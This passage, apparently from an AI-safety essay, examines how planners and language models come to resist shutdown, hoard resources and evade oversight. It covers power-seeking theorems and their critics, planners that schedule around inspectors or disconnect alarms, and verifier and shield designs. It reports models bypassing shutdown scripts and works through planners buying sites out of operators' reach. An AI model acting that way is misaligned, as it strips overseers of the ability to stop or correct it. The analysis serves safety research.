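The pump planner had no information that anyone wanted the pump to stop, but Schlatter and colleagues warned their language models about the shutdown script. Thorstad is not surprised that some models bypassed the script, since they had instructions to finish the maths problems and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. To that extent, a shutdown was a disturbance for the models, as it was for the pump planner.

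But these models could respond to instructions. An added instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, although it was still 72% in Grok 4. Stating that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Such instructions could not influence the pump planner, because its model cannot represent a request from an operator.

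Thorstad cautions that this was one study of one task, in which carrying on did no harm. The later DeepMind tests also weaken the case for reading the behaviour as self-preservation. The three models tested stopped resisting when the researchers told them they were being shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

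## Acquiring resources through capacity and reliability variables

A planner can also raise its score by getting more to work with. Suppose the company that owns the plant uses a second planner to assign servers to computing jobs. Its planning model contains a number C for capacity and an action that changes it:

- AddServer: afterwards C is one higher, and the score is lower by the server's price.

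Each unit of capacity costs 2 and produces output worth 3, so every added server raises the score by 1 and the planner adds as many as the model allows. It does so whether a server was idle, running the payroll or forwarding the plant's alarms to the operators' phones, because "capacity goes up by one" accurately describes all three cases. The model does not represent ownership, rivals or power, and the executor may even choose which server to take.

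The planner takes a server whenever its modelled price is below 3. If the price covers only the running costs, the company as a whole gains only when those costs plus the value of the server's previous use total less than 3. At a price of 2, the company loses on every server whose previous use was worth more than 1.

### Shadow prices

The 3 in this example is a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable score would rise if a limit were one unit looser. Shadow prices are less obvious when several limits interact. Suppose an ordinary job is worth 3 and a large job 5. Every job needs a server and a kilowatt of electricity, and a large job also needs a memory bank. With the limits below, the best plan runs 40 large jobs and 60 ordinary ones, for a score of 380.

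| Resource | Limit | Best score with one more unit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 383 | 3 |
| Memory banks | 40 | 382 | 2 |
| Electricity (kW) | 150 | 380 | 0 |

An extra memory bank is worth only 2 because the additional large job displaces an ordinary one. Most software for such problems computes shadow prices as a by-product of finding the plan.

The planner acquires a resource if the resource is available in the model for less than its shadow price. Shadow prices change as the planner acquires resources. Once it has 150 servers, another server is worth nothing without another kilowatt, but the two together are worth 3. A planner that began by acquiring servers will therefore start acquiring electricity as well if the pair is available for less than 3.

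If the model omits a resource, the planner ignores how much of it a plan uses. For example, the servers may share a cooling system with the operators' control room, and a plan that overloads the cooling will score no worse for it.

### Buying reliability

A planner may acquire resources for reliability as well as capacity. Suppose the planner has one task worth 1,000,000 and can run copies of that task at several computing sites. Each site works 90% of the time, independently of the others, and one working site is enough. With n sites, the chance of success is 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

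| Sites | Chance that at least one works | Expected gain from the last site added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 90,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 9,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 900 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 90 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 9 |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 0.9 |

If each site costs 50, the planner buys five, because the fifth adds 90 in value and the sixth would add only 9. If each site costs 5, the planner buys six, so cutting the price to a tenth adds only one site. Making the task ten times as valuable has the same effect.

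Demand for reliability therefore levels off, unlike demand for linear output. At any price below 3, the planner in the first example takes every server the model allows, and at any price above 3 it takes none. To predict how much a planner will acquire, an engineer should first look at how the score depends on each resource.

The planner's demand for sites levels off only if sites have a positive price. If they are free, each additional site still raises the chance of success slightly, so the planner takes them all. (In double-precision arithmetic, the calculated chance stops rising after 17 sites.) Demand also levels off separately for each task. At a price of 50, a thousand such tasks that cannot share sites would need 5,000 sites, so the planner's demand grows as its list of tasks grows.

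### Stopping one site out of five

An operator who stops the only site stops the task. If there are five sites, each site's stop button still works, but the task continues unless the other four happen to be down, which has a probability of one in 10,000. The planner bought the spare sites because of ordinary breakdowns, but they protect the task just as well against an operator stopping a site, like the restart device in the pump example.

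To halt the task, the operators now have to stop all five sites. If each stop command has a 95% chance of getting through, all five get through only 77% of the time.

A single command that stops every site would solve this problem, but it can create another. Suppose the operators use the command 1% of the time and, as with the pump, the engineer models these stops as a fault, but one that all the sites share. A site that the command can't reach doesn't share this fault. If it works 90% of the time, it would add about 9,000 to the expected score, 180 times the usual price of 50. The planner would therefore buy a site outside the operators' control, even though its model doesn't represent the operators or their control.

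### Agents indifferent to part of the world

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a general result about acquiring resources, using a model that divides the world into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one from those the resources make available. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for the regions' final states, and the agent follows the best feasible strategy. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility does not depend on that region's final state.

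A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions in one region that uses up none of the resources it needs and produces some new ones. Let u be the most that the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from region i. Their second theorem can be put as follows:

*Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i needs only resources that the rest of the strategy leaves free, and that its yield makes possible a strategy elsewhere worth more than u. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i.*

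A strategy that extracts nothing from region i achieves at most u in the other regions. The strategy with the cheap lunch achieves more than u there, and its effects on region i don't change the agent's utility. The strategy that extracts nothing is therefore not optimal.

Their first theorem covers resources that may be useless elsewhere, in which case some optimal strategy still extracts them, but others may not. The third extends the result to an agent that cares about region i, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region.

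Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. At the end, it scores the region's weight for every bit set to 1. For example, one region might have four 1s and weight w, and another four 0s and weight 1. If the agent leaves the first region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, so it scores 2 in the second region. If it burns the whole first region, it can flip all four 0s and score 4. Burning the first region gains 2 points and loses 4w, so the agent burns it if w is below a half, which is the average gain per unit of energy.

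The agent in these theorems knows what every action does in every region, and it finds the best strategy exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this is close to assuming omniscience, so the theorems may be of little use for predicting which strategies a limited algorithm will find. The theorems also require that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

The server planner has much less information than this agent. Its model lists only AddServer, so it can't invent new ways to extract resources from the company. But the theorem also requires the agent to be indifferent, and while that is a substantial assumption about the agent, an abstract model satisfies it automatically. The alarm-forwarding server appears in the model only as a unit of capacity, so the score cannot depend on what happens to the alarms. If the added capacity is worth more than its price, the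 theorem's reasoning holds inside the model. If the executor can also reassign that server in reality, the alarms stop.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their result to argue that abundant resources elsewhere would not lead powerful AI systems to leave people alone. An agent can take those resources and people's too, unless taking people's would use up more than it yields. This is right for an agent with linear demand. But an agent that needs only one reliable site for one task would stop at five or six sites, and if enough sites elsewhere are easy to acquire, it has no reason to take any that people are using.

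### Theorems about power

Later theorems replaced regions with a count of possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider a finite MDP and all the ways of distributing a given set of rewards over its states. In a simplified version of their example, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or carry on and settle in any of three other states. If the four final states have different rewards, the shutdown state has the highest in a quarter of the possible arrangements, and the agent does best to avoid shutdown in the rest.

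Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements in their example, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three quarters. The first paper also defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V\*(s, γ) is the best total reward obtainable from s with discount factor γ, and the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has more power if an agent could do well from there with many different goals.

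Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open, but only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They show that seeking power can be a detour, and warn that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek it.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. He also questions using the number of states to predict what an agent will do. If an engineer replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem would imply that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all of these states as much the same, but then the number of states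 was never a good guide to its behaviour.

This objection matters even more for planners with abstract models, because whoever writes the model decides how many states it has. The server planner's model has no shutdown state, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the planner's plans will interfere with shutdown. Splitting or merging states in a model can also change what most reward functions favour, even if the company's computers stay the same.

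Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from how it would behave with rearranged values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Many rearrangements of his preferences would make him a criminal, but that does not make it a matter of luck that he isn't one. The objection is decisive for a formal planner, because engineers know the objective and can solve the model to find which actions are optimal. At a price of 2, the server planner collects servers because each one raises its score by 1, and the proportion of other objectives that would have the same result is irrelevant.

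Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) is equally critical of the theorems about regions. He thinks it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. Designers choose how much weight an agent gives each region, so they could give a high weight to the one where people live. They could also have the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic, and reduce the act's value accordingly. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

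These replies assume an AI that can represent people and their judgements. The server planner has no region for the operators, so a designer has no weight to raise, and the planner cannot estimate what the operators would think of a plan. It is as simple as the agents Thorstad considers implausible, but far less capable, so the harm it can do depends on what its executor lets it take.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources first. For an agent with randomly chosen desires, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance,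 keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

Gallow warns against assuming that these costs are low for an unknown superintelligence, since what counts as a cost depends on what it wants. In a planning model, anyone can look the costs up. An engineer set the cost of AddServer to 2. If it were 4, the planner would leave every server where it is.

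In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for the part of the claim about power that survives such criticism. He treats an agent's options as the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one situation offers every option that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose it. If the first situation extends the range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

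But most real choices involve gaining some options and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict those choices without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each worth either 1 or 0 to the agent. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that values three of the outcomes expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, while an agent that values only one expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The two agents choose differently, so neither option is simply more powerful than the other.

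Tarsney's positive result has a close parallel in planning models. For any objective, adding capacity that is free and can stand idle never lowers the best score, because every old plan is still available. If capacity has a price, whether to buy it depends on the objective. Tarsney expects his results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which describes very few planners with an abstract model.

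He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any suggestion, each of them can get any topping. Likewise, the planner deprives nobody by taking a server that nobody needs. Whether AddServer harms anyone depends on the company's other uses for its servers, which are not in the model.

### Budgets, prices and caps

A budget limits how much the planner can spend, but not how many free resources it can take. With 1,000 to spend and servers priced at 2 each, the planner can add 500 servers. If the inventory also lists unused servers at a price of zero, the planner can add all of those. They could include a backup server for the alarms, which looks unused until the main one fails.

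A more accurate price gives better protection. If losing the backup would cost the company 40 on average, the price should be 42 rather than 2, and the planner will then leave the server alone. It doesn't need to represent the alarms, because the engineer has already included them in the price. The price must also rise as spare servers run out. Losing one of ten backups may do little harm, but if the price reflects only that first loss, a planner with linear demand will take all ten.

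Programs on the early internet exhausted the network capacity they shared. A computer resent a packet of data if the receiver didn't confirm it in time. When the network was busy, confirmations arrived late, so computers sent more copies, which made the network busier. In October 1986, the flow of data between two sites in Berkeley about 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Each sending program tracked its unconfirmed packets and how much the receiver could accept, but it had no variable for the network's capacity or for other users.

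These programs followed fixed rules and did no planning, but they used up shared capacity for the sake of reliability, much as the planner does with its spare sites. The engineer Van Jacobson addressed this by having senders treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. This gave each program a running estimate of how much it could send. The programs still didn't represent other users, but the estimate led them to send less when capacity was scarce.

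Asking for a fixed amount of output instead of the maximum can also limit acquisition. A planner that needs output worth 300 has no use for more than 100 servers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such targets make a powerful agent safe, because the agent could meet its target by building another powerful agent, but the server planner has no action for building one.

A cap is simpler than a price, but its effectiveness depends on what enforces it. If the cap exists only in the planning model, an executor that fills in details may exceed it. If the system that allocates the servers enforces it, it holds for every plan. Either way, the planner can still acquire resources that aren't capped, such as memory banks in the earlier example. The cap also has a shadow price, which is the value to the plan of one more unit of capacity. If the model includes an action for requesting a larger quota,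 and the request lowers the plan's value by less than the extra capacity raises it, the best plan will include that request.

Caps on individual planners don't limit their total use either. Twenty planners with a cap of 50 servers each can take 1,000 servers between them, including the servers that forward the alarms. The company has to keep the alarm servers out of the shared pool to protect them.

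## Why useful models come to include operators, shutdown and resources

Representational confinement tends to weaken as people improve a planning model. A planner usually gets more done if its model includes what interrupts its work and who else needs its servers. Engineers therefore have a reason to add this information, and training tends to favor models that include it. In either case, the engineers may not notice that the model now includes it.

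### Scheduling around the inspectors

Suppose that the plant also runs jobs that take eight hours and produce nothing if anyone stops them early. According to the records, the chance of a stop is 3% an hour in working hours and 0.2% an hour at night. The chance that a job finishes is therefore

by day: 0.97⁸ ≈ 78%
at night: 0.998⁸ ≈ 98%

If its model leaves out the time of day, the planner can use only the overall success rate, which is 88% if half the jobs have run at night, so it has no reason to prefer one start time to another. Once an engineer adds a clock to the model, the planner moves every job it can to the night and gains ten percentage points.

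Most of the daytime stops come from inspectors, who walk round the site during working hours and halt any job that looks unsafe. This model, like the pump planner's, has no variable for the people who cause the stops, so it satisfies only the weak version of representational confinement. Yet the planner now schedules its work for when the inspectors are off duty. Part of the improvement is illusory, because some of the jobs that now finish are unsafe and an inspector would have halted them.

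Suppose the inspectors come on two working days out of five, and the 78% is an average of 48% on those days and 98% on the others. If the planner also has a calendar, its model will include the inspectors' schedule, even though nobody entered it. The planner can then use the other three days with as little risk of interruption as at night.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to make it inevitable that useful models come to include operators, shutdown and resources. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby judged regulators by how unpredictable the outcome remains.

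Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than their paper's title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this table of responses as a model, but every row may contain the same response. If one heater setting keeps a cellar comfortable in all weather, a heater stuck at that setting is a good regulator and, by their definition, a model of the weather. According to Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also mentions criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

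Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They call a controller good if it and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave that set. An observer can then interpret the controller's internal state as a belief about its environment that changes consistently as sensor readings arrive. However, the belief may be trivial. For example, an observer could attribute to the stuck heater a permanent belief that the cellar is in an acceptable state. A controller can therefore keep a plant steady for years without containing any information about its operators.

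### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Newer theorems start from the stronger requirement that an agent does well in many different situations. They show how much an outsider could work out about the world from the agent's choices alone. If the choices determine a model of the world, the agent must contain that information in some form.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that faces the same decision in many altered versions of its environment. An alteration may fix a variable at some value, shift it or add noise to it, and the agent knows which alteration has taken place. Suppose that the agent decides each morning whether to order materials for a job. An order gains 1 if the job runs and loses 3 if somebody stops it, so ordering pays when the chance of a stop is below a quarter. An experimenter now forces a stop with probability q and otherwise leaves things alone. If the agent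 gives up ordering when q passes 0.1, the ordinary chance of a stop, p, satisfies

0.1 + 0.9 · p = 0.25

so p is one in six. An agent without this information could switch at the right point only by luck.

Richens and Everitt use such switching points to prove that, for almost all environments, an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of alterations are enough to recover the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence its score. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may lack some weak causal links, and its error is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

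The words "that influence its score" matter for oversight. In the original alarm-line example, the line has no influence on output, so an agent could meet every condition of the theorem and contain nothing about the line. If operators stop the machinery when an alarm sounds, the line does influence output, and an agent that copes with changes to any part of this chain must encode it. "Almost all" also allows exceptions. A variable might change how widely output varies but not its average, and an agent that maximises the average can ignore it. (A risk-averse planner could not.)

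The theorem also requires that the decision not affect the score by changing the environment. This condition allows ordering materials but excludes cutting an alarm line to prevent stops. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to the excluded decisions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since published an extension.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. They assume a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times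 the best possible chance. An outsider can then give the agent various goals and calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each goal works like a bet. The agent succeeds if it takes action A first and there are then at most k stops in 100 hours of running, or if it takes action B first and there are then more than k. Its first action shows which outcome it is betting on. If it takes B when k is 2 and A when k is 3, the chance of a stop is about 3% an hour.

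For the plant's two stop rates and δ = 0.1, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| True chance of a stop per hour | Goals with up to 101 subgoals | Goals with up to 10,001 subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.2% | 0.67 percentage points | 0.07 percentage points |

In the first column, the permitted error for the night rate is more than three times the rate, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to encode that stops ever happen at night. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion about rare transitions in general. They also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so a model is necessary only for longer tasks.

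In the experiments, agents learned to act in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The result can therefore hold approximately even when that assumption fails, at least in small environments. It shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

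The assumption about the range of goals is much stronger than it may appear. If the state records where the operators are, the agent must be good at goals such as getting them to leave the control room and come back twice, which is not something a company wants from a production planner.

### The theorems of 2026

Real agents see only part of their surroundings and often choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases, provided that δ is below a half. Even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart would have to encode how they follow one another, because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. A planner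 whose objective is a reading on an output meter has a goal of this second kind.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a limit on the average loss. Suppose that an agent bets on whether a job will finish, and picks the less likely result with probability w. It then loses a fraction

w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the best possible success rate, where m is the distance between the job's chance of finishing and one half. If the chance is 90%, an agent that may lose at most 10% can bet wrongly no more than about 11% of the time. If the chance is 52%, betting wrongly every time loses less than 8%, so the same limit doesn't force the agent to encode which result is more likely. Low average loss therefore requires an agent to make only those distinctions that matter enough in its tests. If the tests mix different regimes, such as weeks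 with and without inspections, the agent's internal state has to be sensitive to the regime.

Memory is the subject of Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agent has to work out from experience which of several hidden conditions it is in. Suppose that the plant looks the same to the agent in weeks with and without inspections, but each kind of week requires a different action. The agent's memory must then differ between the two kinds of week by at least

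1 − 2L / (ρ · γᵗ · G)

on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). G is the cost of the wrong action, L is the most by which the agent's total score falls short of the best, ρ is the least chance of reaching the point where the actions differ, and γᵗ is the discount at that time. With G = 10, L = 1, ρ = 1 and γᵗ = 0.9, the difference is at least 0.78. This memory need not contain anything labelled "inspector". It might be a single number that tends to be higher in some weeks than in others.

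Yamin and colleagues' theorem doesn't require an agent's memory to distinguish the two kinds of week if one action is good enough in both. Nayebi states more generally that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions "never tested by the goals". The theorems thus explain why a planner that must cope with frequent stops will come to encode their pattern, but they give no reason to expect it to encode an alarm line whose failure doesn't reduce output.

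### Fixing one failure at a time

Engineers reach similar results without any theorem. When a plan fails, they look for the cause, and if the model leaves that cause out, the natural repair is to add it. Imagine a year of such repairs at the plant:

- A job fails because technicians had taken a pump apart, so an engineer adds the maintenance calendar.
- An inspector halts a job that needed a permit, so an engineer adds permits and inspection times.
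- The payroll department takes back a server at the end of the month, so an engineer adds a list of who needs each server and when.
- A delivery is late because the site's only van was out, so an engineer adds vehicle bookings.

Each change is sensible and improves the next plan. By the end of the year, the model describes who is on site, what they can stop and which resources they rely on. The planner can use the list of server users to avoid payroll's servers at the end of the month, but it can also use the list to claim them a day earlier.

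Learning systems can make such repairs without anyone deciding on them. Some of the planners described earlier already add hypotheses about missing causes when a prediction fails. Companies also have an incentive to build richer models, because a company that pays for one accurate model of its site can reuse it for every new objective. Safety researchers also want richer models, since a planner must be able to represent a side effect before it can avoid one. Richens and colleagues list several other safety proposals that depend on an accurate model of the agent and its environment.

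Unless someone also investigates harm to oversight, this process will add variables for how people interfere with production long before it adds variables for how production can undermine their oversight. When an inspector halts a job, output visibly falls, so inspectors soon enter the model as a source of failure. A plan that cuts the alarm line doesn't reduce output, so nobody investigates it and the alarm line stays out of the model.

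### Whether a scientist has to model itself

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far such pressures would go in much more capable systems. Ngo thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, by which he meant knowing that it is an AI and that people are training it. He saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree, from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people moving around in bodies. He thought a file of particle collider results was very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body the system controls.

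Yudkowsky thought an AI that did science would be much more dangerous than one that proved theorems. Humans would have to judge its scientific results, which they don't have to do for proofs. The AI would also have to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. On many interpretations of science, it would have to design experiments too, which is already a form of planning because it involves searching for arrangements whose consequences distinguish between hypotheses. Yudkowsky accepted that a system restricted to data it had no part in producing would lack one dangerous feature, but he knew of no use for such a system that would be enough to protect the world from other AI systems.

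He also distinguished whether science requires a model of oneself from whether a system that does science is so close to having one that training could produce one by accident. He compared this to a system trained only to drive red cars, which never needs to drive a blue car but could drive one just as well. Ngo replied that self-modelling is probably hard to acquire without strong pressure towards it.

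Ngo later suggested measuring this pressure, for an AI that designs nanomachines, by comparing the extra reward it gets from starting to model humans with the extra reward it gets from improving at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that humans didn't acquire their abilities in this way. He argued that our ancestors gained a reproductive advantage from chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same genes turned out to enable humans to build nuclear power stations, even though power stations had given no ancestor such an advantage. Ngo thought this held only because each human generation has to learn everything again, and they didn't discuss the point further.

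For a formal planner, one can calculate the quantity Ngo asked about. Suppose that an eight-hour job is worth 100 if it finishes, and that running it at night costs an extra 10. A planner with only a clock does best by running the job at night, for an average of 98 − 10 = 88. If it also knows the day of the week, it can run the job on a working day without inspectors, for 98, so the hidden copy of the rota is worth 10 per job. If night work costs nothing extra, the planner already gets 98 and the rota is worth nothing. The inspectors have the same power to stop jobs in both cases, but the company can influence how much the planner gains from information about them.

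Yudkowsky's objection has little force against a hand-written model, because improving the description of a pump does not add a variable for inspectors. The objection is more serious for learned models, which can acquire knowledge that nobody intended, as the language model that identified Paris from distances did.

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that narrow AI would become better at research than the least able humans before anyone built a general system. Because those humans' brains work so much like Einstein's, he thought it would be surprising if narrow AI got stuck between the two. Yudkowsky suspected that it would get stuck below both. AI systems have since gone far beyond what either man was discussing, but the most capable are language models trained on human writing, which is full of information about people, so their success doesn't settle how well a system without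 such information could do science.

### Where narrow models stay useful

There is little pressure to include people in a model when they make little difference to the score. Chess and formal proof are the clearest cases, since the rules determine whether a move is legal or a proof is valid. Predicting how a protein folds is similar. Yudkowsky didn't believe that building nanomachines was so similar to protein folding, but he said that if it posed no new kind of intellectual problem, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program.

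Narrow models can also stay useful in workplaces if interruptions lose little work. Suppose the plant's eight-hour job saves its progress every ten minutes. A ten-minute stretch finishes without a stop about 99.5% of the time by day and 99.97% at night, so the time of day now changes the chance of finishing by less than half a percentage point. The planner has little reason to avoid the inspectors, even if its model includes a clock. Crediting the planner for stopped jobs as if they had finished would remove that reason entirely, an approach similar to Holtman's design.

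Ngo pointed out that models can also be kept narrow by having people do what a less general AI cannot. A planner that proposes only the order of the jobs can be very useful to a manager who knows about permits and inspections. This takes staff time, and the planner won't stay narrow if the company trains it on the manager's corrections, because they contain the information it was supposed to lack.

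### The dilemma of representation

Outside these domains, leaving oversight out of the model and including it both have drawbacks. The original alarm-line example supports including it, because a rule that the line must stay on works only if the model includes the line and the overloaded circuit.

Another version of the plant favours leaving it out. A day's run produces 10 tonnes if nobody stops it, and operators respond to alarms by stopping 10% of runs. The planner can add some rewiring that costs 0.5 tonnes and, in reality, disconnects the alarm so that no stops occur. It can also run the job at night, which costs 0.3 tonnes, when tired operators respond to only half the alarms. The predicted outputs depend on what the model includes:

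| What the planning model includes | Normal run by day | Rewiring by day | Normal run at night | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 10% chance of a stop | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.7 | Normal run by day |
| Alarms and how operators respond to them | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | Rewiring |
| The same, with a rule that the alarm must stay connected | 9.0 | Forbidden | 9.2 | Normal run at night |

The planner with the least information treats the operators best, since in its model nothing it does can prevent a stop. With the fuller model, the planner has a reason to disconnect the alarm. The rule prevents this but doesn't ensure that operators respond to the alarm, so the planner moves the job to a time when fewer of them do. The engineer could add a second rule about how many alarms must get a response, but that would require a better model of the operators' attention, which might reveal more ways to avoid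 them.

The planner with the clock has enough information to avoid the inspectors, but its model has no inspection variable that an engineer could use to write a rule protecting them. The company could still require the planner to run most jobs in working hours, but someone would first have to notice that the night shift's record was excellent because no inspectors were there.

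## Checking a plan against an independent, more detailed model

A planner with no information about the alarm can cut the alarm line by accident, while one that can predict what the alarm does may have a reason to disconnect it. A company can avoid choosing between these risks by using two models. The planner keeps its narrow model, and a separate program checks each finished plan against a model that includes the alarm line, the operators and the servers they rely on. The checking program doesn't search for productive plans, so knowing about the alarm gives it no reason to remove it.

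### From proposal to fallback

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then supplies a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the plant, a check could run like this:

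1. The planner proposes the high setting, which scores 12 in its own model.
2. The world model predicts what this setting does to the machinery, the circuits and the alarm line.
3. The specification requires that the plan raise the chance of a dead alarm line by no more than one in 10,000, compared with the usual manual schedule.
4. The verifier accepts the plan if it can show that the plan meets the specification. If it can't decide, it rejects the plan.
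5. After a rejection, the executor runs a fallback, in this case the manual schedule.

The specification in step 3 is a one-sided version of graded causal confinement with ε = 0.0001, except that its probabilities come from a model of the plant instead of the plant itself.

That model doesn't need to be exact. Suppose the circuit can carry 120 kilowatts and the alarm line needs 5. Nobody has measured what the machinery draws on the high setting, but an engineer is confident that it is between 100 and 118. A checker that uses the middle of this range calculates a total of 114 and accepts the plan. A checker that allows for the whole range finds that the total could reach 123 and rejects it. If the true draw is 117, only the second checker protects the line. Researchers in formal methods call the second checker's model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can really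 happen and some things that can't. The drawback is that this checker would also reject the high setting at a plant where the machinery draws only 105, which the circuit could safely carry.

Using a wide range can allow for an imprecise figure, but it can't correct for a circuit missing from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include completeness in their definition, meaning that the world model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier can't establish that the model is complete.

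The fallback needs checking too, since the executor runs it whenever the verifier rejects a plan.

### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers have long used similar arrangements, called runtime assurance, to get good performance from controllers they can't fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simple, well-tested one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't recover from. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has flight-control laws designed for that aircraft and a backup based on those of the older 747.

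Suppose a tank overflows at 100 centimetres, the level can rise by at most 4 centimetres a second, and the backup needs 3 seconds to close the valve. The switch must act by the time the level reaches 88 centimetres. It needs no information about the complex controller's objective, so the company can replace that controller without proving anything new about it. A later variant predicts at each step whether the backup could still recover after one or two more steps, so its guarantee only has to cover a short period at a time.

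The alarm line is harder to protect this way. If the high setting cuts the power at once and the backup can't restore it, there is no safe point to switch during the run, so the check has to come before the first step.

Shielding does more of the computation in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) introduced it for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A program starts with all the modelled states that satisfy the specification. It repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, until no such states remain. For example, it removes a state in which the alarm still works but its battery will run out before anyone can recharge it. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the remaining set.

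A shield can give the planner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it. Replacing the action afterward leaves the planner's model unchanged.

### Harm under several theories

A company may have several theories about the plant and not know which is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on the probability of harm for this situation. The checker gives each theory a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. If the true theory starts with weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δ · w. When that holds, the real chance that plan π does harm is at most

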